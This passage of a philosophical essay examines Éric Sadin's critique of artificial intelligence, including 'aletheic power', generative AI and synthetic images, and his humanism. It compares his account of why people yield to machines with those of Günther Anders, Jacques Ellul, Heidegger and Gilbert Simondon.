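In his 2020 review, Díaz Rodríguez complained that Sadin has a very crude idea of truth as correspondence, in which a statement is true if it matches the facts. Díaz Rodríguez doesn't develop this objection, but it is fair, because Sadin wavers over whether the machines get the facts right. Sadin told Cortes that they can evaluate reality more reliably than people. In the same interview, he denied that medicine stands to gain most from automated diagnosis and pointed out that AI had failed to predict the pandemic. If the systems are unreliable, people should trust them less until somebody improves them, but if they are reliable, Sadin needs another reason for people not to obey them.

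Most of Sadin's argument does not depend on Heidegger's theory of unconcealment. He argues that systems assess situations, institutions act on the assessments, and the people affected have nobody to argue with. Ellul is a closer precedent. In a passage from *The Technological System* that Sutherland quotes, Ellul wrote that the computer's view of the world "seems more true to us than the reality we live in". He asked how anyone could prove the computer wrong, when pointing out one of its laughable errors makes no difference to its standing. "Regime of truth", a phrase Sadin shares with Michel Foucault, also describes the job interview better than *aletheia*. Sadin reads Foucault, whose history of madness he cited to Kukso.

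Sadin's argument comes closest to needing Heidegger's when the machine's judgments are correct. Sutherland compares Heidegger's fear of losing access to "a more primal truth" with Sadin's fear that people will come to see the real "only through the prism of pixels". Sadin also writes that the openness of the real requires uncertainty and lasting doubt. On this view, even a reliable hiring test would do harm, because recruiters would have less reason to meet people who might surprise them. This resembles Heidegger's thinking, but Sadin defends it by appealing to human dignity and freedom. Heidegger rejected humanism and could not have accepted that defence.

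### Synthetic language and images

The systems Sadin described in 2018 mostly measured things such as traffic or reaction times. Generative AI produces sentences and pictures, which are less closely tied to the facts. *The notion of truth put to the test by artificial intelligence* (2025), an article in *Semiotica*, argues that machine-made statements are neither true nor false in the way human ones are, and stresses that machines cannot anchor themselves in reality through perception. Generative AI differs from the earlier systems in degree, since a chatbot can also look things up or receive sensor data.

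Sadin told Libération that a language model picks whichever word has most often followed the previous one, and so tends to repeat what people have already said. He thinks people, by contrast, speak by association and don't know in advance what they will say next. He calls the machine's product *thanatologos*, a language of death. His technical description is too simple, because a language model calculates probabilities from the whole preceding passage rather than from counts of word pairs, and it can write sentences that nobody has written before. Its use of probability therefore doesn't show that its language is dead. Sadin's better argument is that writing helps to form thought and many pupils have given it up. That loss would matter no matter how original the machine was.

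Sadin fears what he calls generalized indistinction among images, where nobody can tell where a picture came from or what kind it is. He told Libération that a society needs common points of reference as well as common principles, and that without them people stop understanding one another and violence becomes more likely. The tools that make these images also let anyone create a picture of whatever they wish for. His example is the video of Trump and Netanyahu in a Gaza turned into a "new Riviera". He says such pictures make any whim seem possible and establish a conception of the real freed from all truth.

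Sadin's account of language extends his 2018 thesis. That year he predicted, in a passage Sutherland translates, that chatbots would become "almost exclusive interfaces" between people and the real. In 2025 he calls them "robotised oracles", and he told Libération that people now use them as psychological coaches and expect omniscience from them. Aletheic power has spread from narrow verdicts to almost any question, and its basis has changed. People trust Waze because it is right about the traffic, while a chatbot, on Sadin's account, finds the words most likely to touch the person it addresses, chiefly to sell them something.

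Sadin had brought the two ideas together in *La Vie spectrale*. Arroyo reports that the book compares digital systems with the ghost in *Hamlet*, who drives the prince to act by telling him the truth about his father's death. This comparison still describes aletheic power, but the book's Spanish edition, *La vida espectral* (Sadin, 2024), places the chapter on generative AI in a part called "The refabrication of the real".

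The images do require a revision. A synthetic video need not give a verdict or call for any particular action, so Sadin's 2018 reason for crediting machine results with a truth value doesn't apply to it. The new images also give each person a private version of the world, whereas the algorithmic regime of truth was supposed to leave people no room to disagree. Both could happen at once, and the images might even strengthen the regime, since people who can't trust what they see have more reason to ask a machine what is real. Sadin doesn't make that connection in the Libération interview, and his argument would be stronger if he did.

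## Why people yield to machines, for Anders and for Sadin

An employer can make job applicants accept a machine's decision, but most people who let a chatbot write their letters do so willingly. Anders's best-known explanation for this willingness is that people feel inferior to the things they have made and are ashamed of it. Sadin thinks they go along cheerfully because they believe machines will improve their lives.

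### The gap between making and imagining

Anders dedicated the first volume of *The Obsolescence of Man* to his father, the psychologist William Stern, whom he credited with giving him the notion of human dignity. Dawsey (2026) explains in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* that the book's central idea is what Anders called the Promethean gap. People can now make far more than they can imagine, feel or answer for. Engineers can build a hydrogen bomb but can't adequately picture what it would do, and an air force that kills hundreds of thousands of people can't mourn them. Anders thought that human faculties differ in how far they can stretch. The capacity to produce seemed to have no limits left, while imagination, feeling and conscience had changed little.

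Anders found the same lag between machines and the human body, which didn't evolve to fit them. Marx had noticed that ideas trail behind changes in the economy, but Anders considered that one example of the lag among many. The gap he describes affects everyone, whatever their rank. Dawsey, who writes for socialist readers, objects that this leaves out the conflict between workers and owners and blames mechanization instead of capitalism.

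The gap helps explain how people can make things they might refuse to make if they grasped the consequences, but not why anyone would want to be more like a machine. Anders attributes that wish to shame.

### Promethean shame

Most people have no part in making the products around them. They see them in shops, as things they can or can't afford, so the products give them little reason to feel proud of human ingenuity. In a passage that Nicholas Carr quotes in Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026), Anders ridicules the idea that a man seeing his first computing machine would exclaim how great people are. The man is more likely to shake his head at what the machine can do, because it "half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame".

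For Anders, man is ashamed before the machine of having been born instead of made. Comunale notes that in the mid-1930s Anders had described shame as a state in which the self wants to escape from itself and finds that it can't. A machine makes this worse. Its makers design it for its task and can improve the next model, while the man has a body that nobody designed. He looks like a faulty construction beside the machine, so he tries to catch up by training his body past its limits. Comunale thinks this anticipates transhumanism, the movement to enhance people by technical means. People end up ready to "welcome their own reification", in Anders's phrase, that is, to be glad of becoming things.

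Anders admitted that he exaggerated on purpose, to bring out what people would otherwise miss. Exaggeration is a reasonable way to draw attention to a feeling, but it doesn't show how many people have it or how much of their behaviour it explains.

### Phantoms in the living room

The 1956 book also gives a motive besides shame. *The World as Phantom and as Matrix* (Anders, 1956), an English version of part of his essay on broadcasting, describes how radio and television deliver events to homes like water from a tap. A viewer sees a football match or an atomic explosion without being there, and can't act on it or answer back. Anders calls the event a phantom because it is "half-present and half-absent". Once the broadcast matters more than the event, the organizers shape the event for the broadcast, and the original becomes a mould for its copies. Families that used to face one another around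 a table now sit side by side in front of a screen.

For Anders, people put up with their conditioning because they enjoy it. He writes that it passes for fun and that nobody tells the victims they are giving anything up, and they even pay for the radio or television set that conditions them.

In *The Obsolescence of Man, Volume I, Part Two*, Anders begins with a fable about a king who dislikes his son's habit of leaving the main roads and forming his own opinions of the world. The king gives him a carriage and horses and tells him that he doesn't need to walk any more. He means that the boy is no longer allowed to walk, and as a result the boy no longer can. Anders then applies the fable to speech, arguing that because the radio talks for people, they don't need to talk, and in time they lose the ability and even the pleasure of it.

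### Sadin's contented nightingales

Sadin wrote in *L'Humanité augmentée* (2013) that people hand decisions to machines out of "faith in an eminently reassuring and intensifying power of existence". In his account, they expect the quality of their lives to keep rising without end. Sutherland presents this as a correction of Anders, and the two do differ. Anders thought people feel small beside the computer, whereas Sadin thinks they feel larger with a phone in their hand. Sadin repeated the point in 2025, writing that people imagine they have extended powers while they become the playthings of mechanisms that serve private interests.

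Sadin opens *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* with a fable about nightingales that shows how he thinks people come to yield to machines. Young nightingales learn to sing by listening to their elders and finding out what their lungs, throats and beaks can do, and later they compete in song when the fine weather comes. One morning some nightingales announce an invention that will spare everyone the scales and the effort. A bird tells an automaton what it wants, and the automaton produces sounds like those the nightingales have always composed. Almost all of them adopt it at once. They say it will free their time for other activities, but no one ever learns which ones. Sadin's moral is that comfort will always win over the tiring use of one's own talents.

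The automata in this story sing no better than the birds, but they are less trouble. People feel shame in Anders's sense only before a machine that outdoes its maker, whereas they can find comfort in any machine that is good enough and saves them effort. Sadin can therefore explain why people use machines that don't impress them, which is hard to explain with Anders's theory of shame.

Sadin's explanation has changed, however. In 2013 he spoke of faith in a better life, and in 2025 he blames our "lazy nature" and a passion for usefulness. In a passage from his 2018 book that Navarro quotes in his review for À contretemps, Sadin traced AI to anxiety. He saw people as vulnerable because life is uncertain and they have to keep making choices that may be wrong, and he thought the promise of AI was to rid them of this vulnerability. The wish to be rid of it is close to the unease that Anders's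 man feels with himself.

Anders is also closer to Sadin than the contrast over shame suggests, because the radio listeners he describes give up speaking for the sake of entertainment. In a 2023 lecture on Anders, reported by Université Laval, the philosopher Mathieu Robitaille treats shame as one cause among several and adds that people eagerly embrace technology because they want an easier life. Sadin corrects Anders's essay on shame, but not the whole book that contains it.

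The two motives are hard to tell apart in practice. A pupil who hands in a chatbot's essay may want a free evening, or she may think her own essay looks poor beside the machine's. Sadin points to the hundreds of millions of people who rushed to use generative AI, but people afraid of falling behind would probably have rushed too. Sutherland thinks Sadin reworks the idea of Promethean shame even while doubting that it exists. In Sadin's account, the low opinion of human beings is mainly Silicon Valley's. It treats hesitation, doubt and errors of judgement as faults to repair, and users pick up this opinion from the products.

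In both Anders's fable of the carriage and Sadin's fable of the nightingales, a convenience destroys an ability, but the fables differ over who is responsible. Anders wrote about a king with a motive, although he blamed mechanization more than capitalism. Although Sadin has spent years attacking companies, none appears in his fable, and the birds bring the invention to one another.

### Ghosts and phantoms

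Sadin also uses the image of spectres. In *La Vie spectrale* (2023), he calls 9 January 2007, when Steve Jobs presented the iPhone, one of the key days in human history. Earlier devices had given people information, but the phone's applications were meant to show them the best thing to do on any occasion. Sadin calls these applications an army of ghosts and their users crowds of Hamlets. Hamlet's ghost brings him one message that changes his life, whereas phone owners react to signals day and night. Sadin had already used the image in an interview for the Argentine newspaper *Clarín*, where he said that companies would compete for a constant presence at people's side, each trying to extend its "spectral empire" (Carmona, 2020).

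These ghosts are almost the opposite of Anders's phantoms. They advise the user, who is expected to act, whereas a phantom is the image of an event that the viewer can do nothing about. The closest match in Anders is a scene in which lovers stroll along the Hudson with a portable radio. He remarks that the programme walks them like a pair of dogs, its voice telling them what to feel and do.

Sadin's later account of synthetic images is closer to Anders's phantoms. He predicts that "true" and "false" will become obsolete and give way to a "phantasmatic atmosphere", in which artificial scenes become part of how people picture the world. Anders had written that the difference between reality and its image disappears once an event counts only as a spectacle. This resemblance does not establish a debt, because Sadin does not cite Anders here. He introduces his ghosts through Shakespeare, and Navarro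 traces the remarks on images to Guy Debord, who wrote about the society of the spectacle.

### What Sadin wants to defend

Sadin's remedy is a humanism that starts from the limits he says Silicon Valley despises. He counts doubt and error among the things that make a person free, because without them nobody would have to judge. He also speaks of a "natural right to use our subjectivity". In *La Vie algorithmique* (2015) he set out three tasks: to protect basic values such as privacy and freedom, to give people good conditions for fulfilling themselves, and to defend public space against private interests. He concedes that European humanism went wrong. He thinks it confused the infinite power of the mind with a wish to escape every limit, and that this led to exploitation and ecological disaster.

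Navarro admires Sadin but thinks he sometimes idealizes the humanist past. The old schools, with their chalk and blackboards, trained critical minds, but they also drilled children into accepting an unequal society. Some French teachers of the Third Republic had pupils hold rulers like rifles.

None of Sadin's three predecessors offers much support for this humanism. Ellul wrote that "we do not understand very well what man is", and that nothing we know would justify calling any part of him inalienable. In 2015 Sadin used that word for the aspects of human beings that ethics must protect. Sutherland suggests that Sadin needs this certainty because, as a polemicist, he has to give his readers some hope. Heidegger objected in his *Letter on Humanism* (1947) that every humanism starts from a fixed idea of what a human being is, and so neglects the question of how human beings are related to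 being itself. Anders did care about human dignity, but he thought of people as unfinished. *La Vie des idées* (2024) places him in a long tradition, going back to the myth of Prometheus, that regards humans as ill-equipped for the world. That sounds like the "fundamental human deficiency" Sadin accuses Silicon Valley of assuming. But Anders concluded that people are free because they don't fit into the world.

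In 2009, Sadin himself mocked naive stories about a pure human core and objected to treating "the human" as "an autonomous metaphysical concept". Sutherland complains that Sadin now treats it that way, and the phrase "innate gifts" in Sadin's 2025 introduction supports the complaint.

The fable of the nightingales avoids this contradiction. Each generation of nightingales has to learn its song from the one before, so one can regret the loss of the song without believing in an unchanging core. Sutherland complains that when Sadin calls the faculties innate, he hides the practices that form them, such as the patient study of the humanities. The fable is about such practices. Sadin would have a stronger case if he kept to it, but a dozen pages later he defends innate gifts again.

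### Whether any faculty is safe from machines

Sutherland's main objection to this humanism is that nobody can reach its ideal. No one has ever been fully autonomous, so any technology or institution can look like an obstacle to autonomy, which makes it hard to say what is unprecedented about AI. Sadin hopes that his readers will find themselves again in "the exquisite sensation of touching printed pages", but printing is a technique too. An unreachable ideal can still be useful if it helps people choose between real arrangements. Sadin's ideal helps when he compares an automated job interview with a conversation, but less when he writes about technique in general.

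Sutherland also argues that no human activity is by definition immune to automation. Machines have already entered care, emotional work and the arts. Anyone who defends a human faculty by claiming that machines will never have it may have to retreat repeatedly. Sutherland worries that this defence also distracts people from the better question of why they should keep certain activities for themselves even when a machine could do them.

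Sadin could answer that the birds were wrong to stop singing, even though the automata could sing too. Singing had given the birds joy, the respect of other birds and a life in common, and an automaton that sings in a bird's place provides none of these. Similarly, the prince in Anders's fable could have kept walking after he got the carriage, and would still have formed his own opinions along the way. On this view, a faculty is worth exercising for what it does for the person who exercises it and for those around her, whether or not a machine has it too. The argument doesn't cover every case, since a patient cares more about getting the right diagnosis than about her doctor's development.

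Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology who published his main book on the subject in 1958, offered a humanism that doesn't set people against machines. He thought people could free themselves by learning to organize technical systems for purposes they had judged for themselves. In Comunale's account, Simondon saw room for people and technical objects to develop together, where Ellul saw an apparatus that captures people. Carmona describes the role Simondon gives people as that of a mediator among machines. Sadin, drawing on Ellul, replies that people submit to the pace of machines, and now to their orders, rather than standing among them.

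That reply is right about many of the systems Sadin discusses. A job applicant can't open the hiring software and adjust it, and a driver can't change what Waze counts as a good route. But the reply describes how companies sell these systems, not what every machine must be like. Simondon lets people ask whether those who live with a technology can understand and rearrange it. Sutherland gives this difference less weight and groups Simondon with Sadin, because both assume that technology deprives people of a freedom they must then win back.

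### Refusing alone and refusing together

In practice Sadin asks people to refuse. He rejects grand utopias and prefers many "concrete, sustained, and cumulative acts" in areas such as work, schools and the law. He told Carmona that testimony should come from where the systems operate, including hospitals, and that people should reject devices that offend their integrity and dignity. In the same interview he called faith in regulation naive because, he said, liberal democracies now write their laws to support the data economy.

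The Paris counter-summit of February 2025 belongs to this programme. Sadin gives it a chapter in *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*, in a part about denouncing the "factory of representations", which suggests he meant the counter-summit mainly to challenge the industry's account of itself. The book ends with a list of demands, though Navarro has the impression that Sadin hardly believes in them any more.

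Sadin's theory of why people yield to machines makes refusal harder to expect than Anders's does. Anders describes people as uncomfortable with machines, and discomfort can turn into protest. If most people are instead delighted by what machines do for them, as Sadin thinks, somebody first has to persuade them that they are losing anything, and nearly all market pressure works against that.

The jurist David Forest, quoted by Sutherland, makes the political objection that Sadin offers no prospect beyond "relying on all those concerned to conduct their own affairs". This unintentionally brings Sadin back to the anti-political language of the technology companies, which also tell people to manage their own lives and expect little of the state. Forest's criticism applies better to a reader who puts down her phone and picks up a book than to the collective refusals that Sadin also calls for,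 which Sutherland compares to the struggles of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. A nurse who ignores her hospital's software may lose her job, whereas a whole ward's staff can make the hospital negotiate by refusing to use it. The staff would then want the result written into a contract or a law, which would require the institutions Sadin distrusts.
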